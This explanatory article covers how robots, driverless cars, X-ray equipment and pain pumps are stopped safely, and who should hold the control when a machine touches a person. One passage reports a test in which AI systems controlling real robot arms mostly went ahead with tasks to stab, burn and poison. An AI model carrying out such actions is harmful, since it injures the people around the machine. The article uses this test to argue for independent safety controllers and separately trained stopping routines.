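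Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, may be more dangerous than the original hazard when a humanoid is walking, because the robot could fall. He wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause where they can. FORT sells safety systems for robots, but the risk of falling follows from the physics. Cutting power immediately is still better when the control system has failed so badly that the limbs are thrashing, because that system can't lower the robot safely.

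### Robots that sit down when someone comes near

In 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show that no humanoids were "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same things. According to Tech Briefs (2025), she also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot.

In September 2026, Agility unveiled its answer, Digit 5, a robot meant to work near people without barriers. It uses AI and sensors to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

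Sitting down early removes most of the danger of a fall, but it takes time. Suppose a robot 1.63 m tall needs two seconds to sit, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. To stay out of reach if the robot falls, the person must be at least 1.63 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.8 m away when it starts to sit. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf may already be closer than that.

When a person is this close, it may be safer for the robot to stand still with both feet on the ground. Prather and Keller suggest that it should also take a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. They offer a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height as one way to decide when to do this, though they don't propose it as a rule.

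Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about working without barriers. According to Claims Journal, humanoids with legs are less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar machines on wheels. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is adding a pendant from FORT that lets a supervisor stop the robot immediately. Digit 5 will ship in 2027.

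Wise pointed out that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, but people buy humanoids for jobs that require touching and handling things. Sitting down does not solve this problem, because a robot that helps someone out of bed can't drop to its knees whenever that person comes near.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In its original proposal, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings.

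The work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, which is taking part. That would mean publication in about mid-2028. By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft under review, and DIN lists a European version of the project that began in January.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out medical and household robots, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It therefore doesn't cover a humanoid that someone steers the whole time with a hold-to-run control, even though that robot would fall just as hard. A later second part will cover how to integrate these robots into a workplace.

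Manufacturers have a large role in this work. Agility proposed the standard, and one of its employees is project leader in the US delegation's leadership group, which also includes people from Boston Dynamics and a robotics trade association. These companies know the machines best, but they also benefit from rules their own robots can meet.

Prather mainly criticizes existing standards for assuming that a robot is stable without active control. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather adds that they overlook untrained users and the emotional influence of human-like machines. The IEEE group recommends new tests as well as safety rules. In one test, testers would knock a robot off balance, then measure the force of any impact and check whether the robot ended up in a safe pose. When the group reported in September 2025, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids.

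Research has also focused on other topics. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

Without an agreed standard, outsiders have little to measure a company's safety work against. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The complaint alone can't establish how dangerous the robots are.

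### Patients, trapped hands and traffic

Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, which they say is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. The humanoid Digit 5 can carry up to about 23 kg, too little to lift an adult. If a stronger humanoid lost power while lifting a patient, both would fall.

A lifting robot on a stable base should first hold still under power, as in a category 2 stop, so someone can check the patient. If the power fails, brakes should hold the arms in place. But a frail person can't stay in the robot's arms for long, so the robot has to lower the patient onto a bed or chair before it shuts down.

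A gripper that has closed on someone's hand has to let go. But a loss of power should not make a robot drop its load, according to an ISO report on grippers and similar tools quoted by Prather and Keller. A gripper can meet this requirement by staying shut without power, which protects a person standing under a heavy box but traps a person whose hand is inside. If a hand is trapped, it is safer for the gripper to stop closing and then open, using either motor power or a manual release. The gripper should not open after every stop, because it might be holding a knife or a pan of hot water.

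A car that cuts its power immediately in fast traffic could stop in a live lane, so it may be safer if it keeps moving for a while. DZone describes a "minimal risk maneuver" for serious faults, in which a driverless car changes lanes until it reaches the shoulder, stops there and informs the emergency services. Exponent (2026) notes that highly automated vehicles perform fallback actions that human operators used to handle.

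A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how pulling over after a collision can cause harm. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

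This account comes from a January 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent did the technical analysis and concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It told the US road safety regulator that a car might try to pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

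A self-driving car with a fault can reasonably pull over, but pulling over after a collision could drag a person trapped underneath. The safer default after a collision is to stay still until someone has checked around and under the car, much as a machine stays off after an emergency stop until someone resets it. More cars will then block traffic after minor bumps, sometimes in the way of an ambulance.

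### What an accidental release costs

People can let go of a held switch by accident, and a poor radio link can also interrupt the permission signal. How much this matters depends on what the machine does when the signal stops.

| Machine | If the release cuts the power | If the release starts a better exit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid | It falls | It stands still, then sits |
| Robot lifting a patient | The patient drops, or hangs until someone helps | The patient waits, then goes back onto the bed |
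| Gripper closing near a hand | It stops closing, or stays shut | It stops closing, and opens if it has caught the hand |
| Car in traffic | It stops in a live lane | It slows and pulls over, unless it has hit something |

If letting go of the control cuts the power, accidental releases make hold-to-continue clearly worse than press-to-stop for the humanoid, the lifting robot and the car. They matter less for the gripper, where letting go early may save the hand.

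The model of the lapse can include them. Let u be the chance of an accidental release in a given minute, and D the damage from a stop, on top of the lost minute of work. If a stopped minute is otherwise worth 0, the advantage of holding over pressing is

e × (−D − A) − u × (G + D)

The first term covers lapses and the second accidental releases. The next table uses the first worked case (e = 0.1, A = −1.01, G = 0.99) and assumes one accidental release every 100 minutes.

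| Damage from each stop (D) | Advantage of hold-to-continue per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.13 |
| 20 | −2.11 |

Hold-to-continue is no longer the better design once D passes about 0.83, a little less than the value of one good minute's work. Most of this penalty comes from lapses, which cause ten of every eleven unneeded stops in the example. If the person lapsed in just one minute out of 100, accidental releases would cancel almost all the benefit of holding, even if the stops themselves were harmless.

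A better exit reduces D for both designs, but it helps hold-to-continue more because that design stops the machine more often. Putting a held switch on a walking humanoid before the robot can get down safely would be a mistake. The robot can also stand still for a second before it starts to sit, so that someone who let go by accident has time to squeeze the switch again.

### A stop that restaurant staff can find

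In 2026 an entertainment robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced too close to a table and sent plates and chopsticks flying. Boran's *The robot didn't go rogue* describes a video of several employees wrestling the robot back while another appeared to be using a phone, as if trying to stop it through an app. Haidilao said that the robot was in "celebration mode" and that staff had brought it closer at a customer's request.

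Boran does not know whether the robot had an emergency stop, and neither the video nor Haidilao's statement makes this clear. If the robot had one, the staff either didn't know about it or couldn't get to it. Boran wants a big red button that staff can hit without thinking, clear rules on distance, and training that assumes customers will do foolish things.

A stop button on the dancing robot's body would have been hard to reach, as on a moving warehouse robot. A wireless button on the wall or a waiter's belt would have been safer. Hold-to-continue would also suit a short performance, since an employee could hold a switch during a three-minute dance and let go as soon as the robot came too near the table.

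If the robot balances on two legs, cutting its power next to a pot of boiling soup could make the robot fall onto the table. A panicking employee can't be expected to consider this, so the button has to trigger a stop that is safe at any point in the dance. For example, the arms could fold in first while the legs keep the robot standing.

### An approved exit for each stage

Gill-Lakhowal (November 2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes a more general method. Engineers would define approved exit states for a robot's actions, so that the robot responds correctly whenever somebody withdraws its permission to act. Physical actions take time, and stopping one halfway can create risks of its own.

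Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A patient may decide that they no longer want to be moved while the robot is working perfectly and harming nobody. The robot then no longer has permission to continue, but a protective stop won't respond because its sensors have no danger to detect.

For a robot that moves a patient from a bed to a chair, the list of exits might look like this:

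| Stage when permission ends | Exit |
|---|---|
| Arms approach the patient | Stop, then move back |
| Arms are under the patient, who is still lying on the bed | Hold still, then slide out slowly |
| Patient has just left the mattress | Lower the patient back onto the bed |
| Patient is between the bed and the chair | Move slowly to whichever is nearer |
| Patient is in the chair, with the arms still behind them | Hold still until a person helps |

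In the fourth stage, the robot keeps moving the patient after permission has ended. This departs from strict hold-to-continue control, and a patient who has just said no might object. This exit movement therefore needs limits on its speed, distance and duration, and a separate emergency stop should still be able to interrupt it.

Some industries already define some exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes. Existing safety functions and the positions valves take when they fail may also define exits, but engineers should check that these cover every stage, and record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

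To test the system, engineers would withdraw permission at random points and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. This can catch mistakes that tests at convenient moments would miss, such as a wrong response to a withdrawal just as the patient's weight leaves the mattress. But random timing rarely hits short stages. If that moment lasts one second in a 60-second transfer, engineers would need 179 random withdrawals for a 95% chance of testing it at least once. They should therefore also run a fixed number of tests in each stage, with a dummy in place of the patient.

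### Two stops on one robot

A robot from the University of Bonn uses a simpler arrangement. It lets a distant person see, speak and handle objects through it, and in 2022 it won a $10 million competition for such machines. Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, describe its two stops:

- A wireless stop makes the arms and head hold their position. It also removes power from the wheels, so that someone can push the robot away.
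- A button on the robot cuts the battery power and shuts everything down, including the computer.

The remote operator is strapped into two robot arms and needs protection too, so the operator's station has a similar pair of stops. The first holds the arms in place but lets the support crew move them by hand after pressing a button on the arm, which makes it better for freeing someone pinned by an arm. The second cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock each joint. It is better when the software is no longer working properly.

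Gill-Lakhowal's method needs an approved exit for every stage, whereas the Bonn robot has only two fixed responses, and a person chooses between them by pressing one of two buttons. Two responses are much easier to test and remember. They are enough for this robot because it weighs about 140 kg and stands on a wide, wheeled base, so it doesn't fall when it loses power. On a walking humanoid, the second button, which cuts power, would cause a fall, so staff would have to know to use the first one whenever they could. The two buttons should look different, and the gentler one should be easier to reach.

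If one of the Bonn robot's arms hits an object at high speed, the arm's own safety system stops it. Unless someone has triggered the manual stop, the software then restarts the arm automatically and moves it gradually back to match the operator's pose. This suited a competition in which the crew could not intervene without ending the run. In a hospital, the object might be a patient, and an automatic restart could repeat the Cruise car's mistake.

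### Who chooses the exit

On the knee arm, engineers can make the stop independent of the learned software by having a separate controller cut the power. But a walking humanoid has to compute how to lower itself safely, using sensors, a model of its body and a plan for the next few steps. If the software that people are trying to stop also does this computation, a safe stop depends on that software working correctly.

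Letting a general-purpose AI decide whether and how to stop would be unwise on current evidence. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a test in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous tasks. The systems explicitly refused only 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one system on one task. The test measured refusals, so it doesn't show how well these systems would carry out a safe exit, but it does suggest that they are poor judges of when a physical action should not go ahead.

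A designer can divide stopping into three parts. People approve a set of stopping routines in advance. When permission ends, a safety controller that the learned software can't change starts one of these routines, and a small separate program carries it out. This program would only need to make the robot stand still and sit down, so engineers could test it far more thoroughly than software that can do any household task. If the program itself is learned, they should train it separately, without any reward for finishing the main task.

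The safety controller still has to determine which exit applies. Cruise's software had a sensible list of responses but selected the wrong one because it misclassified the collision. On a lifting robot, the controller could determine the stage of the lift from force sensors in the arms rather than from the main software. When the sensors disagree, it should select the exit that would do the least harm if it were the wrong one, which is usually to hold still and call for help.

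If a robot has to move into a safe position before it stops, a time limit prevents it from moving indefinitely. If a humanoid takes two seconds to sit, the controller could allow three and then cut the power. The humanoid could still walk 3 metres in that time at 1 m/s, so the controller also has to limit its speed from the moment permission ends. If a robot is carrying a patient, brakes should lock its arms when the time runs out, because cutting the power could drop the patient. People nearby also need a separate control that cuts the power, in case the robot starts to lower itself onto someone.

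## Who should hold the control when a machine touches a person

Even if a robot lifting a patient can safely end the lift at every stage, somebody has to decide when to end it. The nurse holding the switch can see whether the lift is going to plan, but only the patient knows whether the grip hurts or whether they still want to be lifted.

The nurse gives permission for the machine to move, and the patient consents to what it does to their body. Either can be given without the other. A therapist might keep the knee-bending arm going after the patient wants to stop, and a patient might be happy to continue when the therapist can see that the wound is opening.

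Consent to treatment usually works like a press-to-stop control. The patient agrees at the start, and the treatment goes on until they object. Consent to experiments works the same way. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid robot touched older adults while guiding them on a walk. The participants had given informed consent and knew they could withdraw at any time. They were all healthy, so they could realistically do so. Someone who is in pain, drowsy or strapped to a machine may find it harder to object. With a hold-to-continue control, the machine would stop when that person let go, even if they didn't object.

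### X-rays and scanners

US rules on X-ray equipment use both designs and give the operator the control in each. Fluoroscopy produces a live X-ray picture, for example while a doctor guides a tube through an artery. *21 CFR 1020.32 Fluoroscope* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to hold down a control for the whole exposure. This is close to the ideal case for holding, because a needless stop interrupts the picture only briefly, while any unneeded exposure adds to the patient's dose without benefit.

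The rule's one exception is that the equipment may finish the image in progress when the operator stops recording a series of still images. Cutting that image short would expose the patient to radiation without giving the doctor a usable image.

For an ordinary X-ray image, a preset timer ends the exposure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 1020.31 Radiographic Equipment* (2026) also lets the operator end any exposure longer than half a second. People took about half a second on average to let go of a button in Sugimoto's robot experiment, so a shorter exposure would usually be over before the operator could react.

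A CT scanner builds a picture from many X-ray measurements and runs for a planned time. US federal regulations (eCFR) require that the operator be able to stop any scan longer than half a second at any time, and the operator must then set the scan up again before restarting. If a fault affects the scan, the scanner must shut off the X-rays automatically before the total time exceeds 110% of the planned time, which is 11 seconds for a 10-second scan. Fluoroscopy has no planned end, which is a good reason to make it run only while someone holds down a control.

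None of these rules requires a control for the patient. The same regulations do require one for anyone who walks into an X-ray cabinet built for inspecting objects. Any cabinet large enough to admit people must have a control inside that prevents or stops the X-rays and that nobody outside can reset, override or bypass. After the door closes, lights and sounds must also warn anyone inside for at least 10 seconds before the first exposure.

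The difference is partly reasonable. The person in the cabinet is there by mistake, while the patient has agreed to the X-rays and can't feel how large the dose is. But the patient can feel a powered table pressing their arm against the scanner. Staff often move these tables by holding a button, which works if they are watching the arm. The patient would notice the pressure first but has to call out to get the staff to stop.

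A patient in an MRI scanner holds a rubber bulb because the scanner is too noisy for staff to hear them easily. Squeezing the bulb sounds an alarm in the control room, and the operator then talks to the patient and decides whether to end the scan. An accidental squeeze therefore doesn't end a long scan. But the patient can only ask for a stop, and a patient who has fainted can't squeeze the bulb.

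### Surgeons at a console

Surgical robots need a different kind of held control because surgeons use both hands to steer the instruments. Intuitive's da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer. If the surgeon looks up, the instruments stop following the hand controls.

The newer Hugo robot has an open console, so there is no viewer to lean into. *Implementation and outcomes of HugoTM RAS System in robotic-assisted radical prostatectomy* describes three-dimensional glasses for the surgeon and visitors. Only the surgeon's glasses contain the device that activates or locks the robot, so a visitor who leans in can't unlock it. The pistol-shaped hand control has a separate unlocking command, which the surgeon gives with one finger.

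A third robot, Senhance, steers its camera by tracking the surgeon's eyes, which *Senhance Robotic Platform in Pediatrics* lists as a safety feature. The robot also alerts the surgeon when pressure or tension passes a preset limit. Magnetic adapters hold the instruments to the arms, so the team beside the patient can detach them quickly in an emergency.

Unlike a hand on a switch, a head in the viewer shows that the surgeon is in a position to see the instruments, though it doesn't prove they are paying attention. The patient can't give or withdraw consent under anaesthetic, so they have to consent beforehand, and the bedside team has to protect them during the operation.

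IEC has separate standards for surgical robots (IEC 80601-2-77) and rehabilitation robots (IEC 80601-2-78). The knee-bending arm belongs with the rehabilitation robots. The patient is awake and can feel the joint, so there is much less reason to leave the control entirely to a professional.

### A pump that runs on the patient's requests

Hospitals have given patients this kind of control since 1971 through patient-controlled analgesia (PCA). The patient presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of a painkiller, usually an opioid such as morphine, into a vein. Further presses have no effect for a set time, called the lockout, and the pump also limits the total dose.

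Too much opioid makes a patient sleepy and can then slow or stop their breathing. In *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents*, Ocay, Otis and colleagues (2018) call it a key safety measure that a sleeping or sedated patient will not press the pump's button for more. The patient doesn't hold the button down, but the pump gives nothing further when the patient stops pressing, just as a hold-to-continue machine stops when its user lets go.

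A stop button would fail on the pump because an overdose would leave the patient too drowsy to press it. A patient that drowsy in an MRI scanner would also be unable to squeeze the call bulb.

Patients can still overdose on doses they requested. Staff commonly set the lockout to 6 minutes, but an opioid can take 7 to 15 minutes to reach its full effect. In the slowest case, a patient could take doses at 0, 6 and 12 minutes before feeling the full effect of the first one. Ocay and colleagues cite studies in which a longer lockout made little or no difference, although it ought to help.

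*Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) describes a 69-year-old man who used an opioid pump after neck surgery. He was awake until 02:45. Staff found him unresponsive at 04:05, and he died. The pump gave only the doses requested with the button, and the paper does not mention anyone else pressing it. The man also had kidney disease and was taking gabapentin, both of which raise the risk of respiratory depression. A dose he requested while awake could have kept building up after he fell asleep.

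A robot arm has an advantage over the pump because it stops pushing within a fraction of a second after the patient lets go, while nobody can take back a dose already in the blood.

Some pumps also deliver a steady background dose that the patient doesn't have to request. Comparing them with request-only pumps is about the closest medical test of whether patients are safer when the pump gives a dose only if they ask. Studies of adults found that slowed breathing was more common with the background dose. A later analysis of randomised trials found no significant difference, and Ocay and colleagues describe the evidence on children as limited and weak.

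A review found that patients using patient-controlled pumps had less pain and were more satisfied than patients given opioids in other ways. Side effects were about as common in both groups, except that itching was more common with the pumps. The protection that patient control should offer in theory is not strong enough to show up in the overall rate of side effects. *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, on practice in German hospitals, lists some things that can undermine this protection, including other sedatives and a wrongly programmed pump.

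### When someone else presses the button

The protection disappears if a relative presses the button, because the pump can't detect who pressed it. The Patient Safety Authority's *Newsletter January 2019* (2019), from a Pennsylvania state agency, reports that a woman had been pressing her husband's button while he slept, and he needed an antidote for the overdose. She presumably wanted to keep him comfortable.

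Tanzi's *Reassess safe practices to avoid PCA-by-proxy events* describes a similar mistake by a hospital employee assigned to stay with an agitated and confused patient after surgery. He thought she couldn't press the button, so he gave her seven doses during a four-hour shift, about one every half-hour. She had no lasting harm.

He knew about the 6-minute lockout, which alone would have allowed 40 doses in that time, so he may well have thought he was being careful. But the lockout only limits how fast the drug can be given. The patient's request was the only check on whether she needed it, and he had replaced her request with a schedule.

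In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about such cases. According to *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005), the commission's database then contained only one error of this kind, while another organisation had received 6,069 reports of errors of all kinds with these pumps. Both figures come from voluntary or partial reporting, so they are weak evidence of how often relatives press the button.

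Hospitals allow a nurse or parent to press the button on an opioid pump for patients who can't press it themselves. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* summarises the results of this practice in children.

| Study | Who pressed | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,079 children, average age 4 | Nurse or parent | 39 needed resuscitation and the antidote; none died |
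| 302 children | Nurse, compared with doses at intervals | About as many adverse events either way |
| 212 children | Nurse or parent, all trained | Minor events in 4% |
| 107 infants and preschoolers | Nurse or parent | 1.9% needed the antidote |

In the largest study, about one child in 260 had a serious event, and a third of those children were less than three months old. These figures do not support a blanket rule that only the patient may press. But the people pressing in these studies had been given that job, and in at least one of the studies they all had extensive training. The hospital companion, by contrast, thought of pressing as help with a stiff button.

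Who should hold the control also depends on the machine's purpose. In *Patient and/or family controlled palliative sedation with midazolam for intractable symptom control*, Aretha, Panteli and colleagues (2009) gave eight people dying of cancer a sedation pump that either the patient or a caretaker could activate. They observed no slowed breathing. Eight patients are too few to establish that caretaker control is safe, but it makes sense here because sedation was the aim and a sedated patient can't ask for another dose.

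Ocay and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag on the patient's thumb, so that the pump responds only to that hand. A robot maker could do the same with a patient's switch. A therapist or relative could then stop the knee arm but couldn't give the patient's half of the permission.

### Two dancers and two emergency stops

The pump has one button and one patient, but in the study reported in *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025), several people held different controls over machines that touched someone else. A team led from the University of Nottingham ran five three-day workshops over 15 or 18 months (the paper gives both figures) in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms. Some of the dancers had disabilities and wore prostheses.

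The team connected two robot arms so that the second copied the first. One dancer moved the first arm by hand while holding the guiding buttons at its end. Another dancer responded to the second arm, often touching it. Two colleagues each watched one arm and held its emergency stop. Another colleague ran the software, and an artistic director decided when each exercise began and ended.

The second dancer was the person acted on, and she had no control of her own. The dancer with the guiding buttons had something close to a hold-to-continue control over both arms, but the second arm might hit the second dancer, not her.

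Benford and colleagues describe three incidents in detail.

| Date | What moved the arm | What happened | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A dancer guiding it faster and faster | It reached a preset limit and froze | Nobody; the limit was automatic |
| February 2024, during a dance | A dancer guiding the first arm with her eyes shut | The second arm's gripper touched the other dancer's back | Nobody |
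| February 2024, before a dance | A recording made on the other arm | It moved close to a seated dancer's thigh | The colleague with the emergency stop |

In the second incident, the colleague with the emergency stop looked distressed and kept her hand over the button. She thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and said afterwards that she had asked herself, "should I make the decision to shut it down?" The dancer, who had felt the arm coming and ducked, described it as one of her nicest moments with the robot.

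A sensor that stopped the arm on contact would have ended a dance that both dancers enjoyed. Letting the dance continue was right, but the colleague had to guess from the dancer's style what the dancer already knew. The only person with a hold-to-continue control had her eyes closed, so she couldn't have seen a reason to let go.

In the third incident, the dancer had taken off her prostheses and was leaning back on cushions while the team tested a replayed movement. Someone had started the wrong recording, which came from a robot arm with different surroundings. For about ten seconds people glanced at each other, shifted and made worried noises, but nobody spoke. The dancer drew in her arms and looked at the colleague with the button. Then the robot arm changed direction and moved quickly towards her legs. The colleague pressed the button about two seconds later.

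The arm stopped with a loud clunk, yet the colleague recalled thinking "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". She also said she worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was having a great time. Her hand was over the button the whole time, so she could reach it easily. A designer could address her first worry by letting people practise and giving the button a clear click or light. Her second worry is harder to solve through design, because she was deciding for someone else.

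During the replay nobody was holding a guiding button, so the only protection was press-to-stop. With a held switch, the seated dancer could have stopped the arm by letting go when she became uneasy, instead of looking at her colleague. In the earlier dance, she would have had to hold the switch while moving freely, and might have dropped it for reasons unrelated to the robot.

One clear case is enough to show that a careful person with a stop button under her hand may hesitate for social reasons, but five workshops can't show how often this happens. The team reduced 60 video clips to 13 and then chose three that illustrated its themes. It didn't compare alternative controls or report how many hours were danced. Professional dancers are also unusually good at sensing a partner and getting out of the way, so a frail patient would probably have fared worse in the second incident.

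After the third incident, the team discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button. The robot expert is more likely to spot a wrong recording, while the dance expert is more likely to recognise deliberate risk. Neither would know what the dancer felt, so giving her a control as well would be more useful.

### Letting the patient hold a switch too

The therapist and the patient could each hold down a switch that takes little force, as workers inside a robot's safety fence do. The robot arm would move the patient's knee only while both switches were held, and only the therapist could start each movement.

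Suppose the therapist would stop 70% of harmful movements in time and the patient would stop 80%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 6% of these movements. Their misses are probably not fully independent, because a movement that does damage without hurting is hard for either of them to detect. Having two people hold the control would also roughly double the accidental stops. If each person lets go by mistake once every 100 minutes, the arm stops needlessly about once every 50 minutes. These extra stops matter little if the arm can stop safely anywhere in the movement.

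The therapist may also watch less closely because the patient has a switch. A clinic would have to make clear that the switch does not replace the therapist's duty to watch.

Some patients can't hold down a switch. A paralysed person may be able to press a pad briefly with a cheek or blink at a camera, but not sustain either signal for a whole treatment. The robot could ask that person to approve each small step, much as a pain pump waits for each request. After each step, it would stop and stay in place until the next approval.

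Step-by-step approval has an advantage for people who respond slowly, because the overrun can't exceed one step, whereas with a held switch or a stop button it depends on how quickly the person can signal. The next table assumes the arm bends the knee at 5 degrees a second and needs approval every 10 degrees.

| Time the patient needs to signal | Overrun with a held switch | Longest overrun with step-by-step approval |
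|---|---|---|
| 0.53 s | 2.7 degrees | 10 degrees |
| 2 s | 10 degrees | 10 degrees |
| 4 s | 20 degrees | 10 degrees |

A 90-degree bend that takes 18 seconds without a pause would take 54 seconds with nine approvals of 4 seconds each. The arm could pause less often by taking large steps in the easy part of the movement and small ones only near the end, where a few degrees are most likely to hurt.

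A push against the robot could also count as a refusal. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a robot arm covered in touch-sensitive skin and programmed to pull back when somebody pressed it. Participants pressed pads on the moving arm with one finger, at different strengths, and rated, among other things, whether they felt in control. Their attitude toward robots was already positive, averaging 4.4 out of 5, with nobody below 3.

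Pushing something away needs no training, and a person who can't speak or find a button may still be able to do it. But these participants chose to press the arm, and it wasn't holding them. A patient may be too weak to push, or may push on the robot for balance when it should hold still. And an arm that supports someone's leg can't spring back without dropping the leg, so a push would have to start a safe exit that engineers had approved for that stage.

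A person can only agree to contact they expect. *Mirror Skin* (2025) proposes using the robot's skin as a mirror-like display of where the robot is about to touch. Someone who sees their sore shoulder appear on the robot's forearm can object before contact starts. A blind patient would need the same information in speech.

*PrioriTouch* (2025) instead has the robot adapt to each user's preferences when several parts of its arm touch the body at once, as might happen during a bed bath. Stored preferences would help most when a person can't say where they are sore. But they record what the person wanted earlier, and a preference for gentle washing doesn't mean the person wants a wash now.

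### China's proposed rule on intimate contact

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would require the user to actively confirm any intimate physical interaction, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua by 周 and 张 (2026), *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. Robots would also have to keep identifying themselves as robots, and could not encourage emotional dependence.

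The rule is aimed at robots that work close to people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. Stan (2026) adds in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that users would give the confirmation in advance, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. The standard is one of nine the ministry plans for humanoids. The public can comment on the plan from 3 to 9 December, so the detailed requirements may still change a lot.

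Requiring a robot to ask for confirmation before contact is stricter than letting it touch people until they object, because the robot cannot treat silence as agreement to begin. Once the user has confirmed, however, the contact continues until someone stops it, as with any press-to-stop machine. The reported plan includes a one-touch control that switches off the robot's emotional mode, but no matching control for physical contact.

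Separate guidelines from China's science ministry partly fill that gap. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they ask developers to let people intervene manually to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities are also asked to prevent manipulation and improper inducement. The guidelines cover research and development, and don't specify whether the person being touched must be able to reach the control.

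The drafters will also have to decide who counts as the user. In a care home, the user might be the resident, the nurse operating the robot, or the resident's daughter, who signed the contract. If the daughter can confirm for her mother, the rule has the same weakness as a pain pump whose button a relative can press. The standard could require confirmation from the person the robot will touch, and let someone else confirm only if that person can't.

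Defining how long a confirmation lasts would also help. One given on Monday morning for help with washing shouldn't cover Tuesday, or a different carer's instructions an hour later. For a short action such as fastening a button, one confirmation and an easy way to stop are probably enough. During a 20-minute bath, the robot could ask again before it moves to another part of the body.

### When holding on is not consent

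A patient may hold the switch because a therapist has told them to. They may not want to seem difficult, or may fear that the clinic will end the treatment if they keep stopping it. The arm then receives a continuous signal, but the patient has not willingly agreed to anything. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem in factories, where workers formally agree to work alongside robots without understanding what this involves. Earlier work called this the "illusion of informed consent".

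Pain pumps show that button presses can understate or overstate a patient's pain. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* notes that some patients in pain don't press, often because they fear an overdose or addiction. Others press with little pain because they misunderstand what the button is for. Ocay and colleagues mention a teenager who pressed partly to relieve anxiety, and patients who press the nurse's call button by mistake and get no drug.

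These cases suggest that we shouldn't infer much from someone holding a switch, but they don't make a stop button better. A reluctant patient with a stop button has to object in a way that everyone in the room will notice. The colleague at the dance workshop found that hard, even though she was responsible for doing it. A patient holding a switch only has to relax their hand, and can say they were tired if anyone asks.

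That benefit is lost if the therapist responds by saying "squeeze it again, we're nearly done". Staff would have to accept a release without asking for a reason, and wait for the patient to offer to continue. The software could also record how often a patient lets go and how soon the treatment resumes. Hospitals already track the use of pain pumps in a similar way, dividing the number of presses by the number of doses delivered. The ideal is 1, and a figure above 2 may mean that the patient's pain is poorly controlled or that they have misunderstood the button. On the knee arm, a patient who lets go ten times in a session and resumes within a second each time may be giving in to pressure or may have a weak hand, so someone should talk to them.

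A frightened person may be unable to use either control. They may freeze with a three-position switch in the middle, where the machine keeps running, or clench it but be too frail to push it through to off. A patient's version would have to switch off with less force, so it would also stop by accident more often.

Confusion is harder to deal with than fear, because the person may not connect the switch with the machine. Someone with advanced dementia may grip whatever a nurse puts in their hand. In that case a held switch is worse than no switch, since it records consent the person never gave. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* notes that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care even without this complication.

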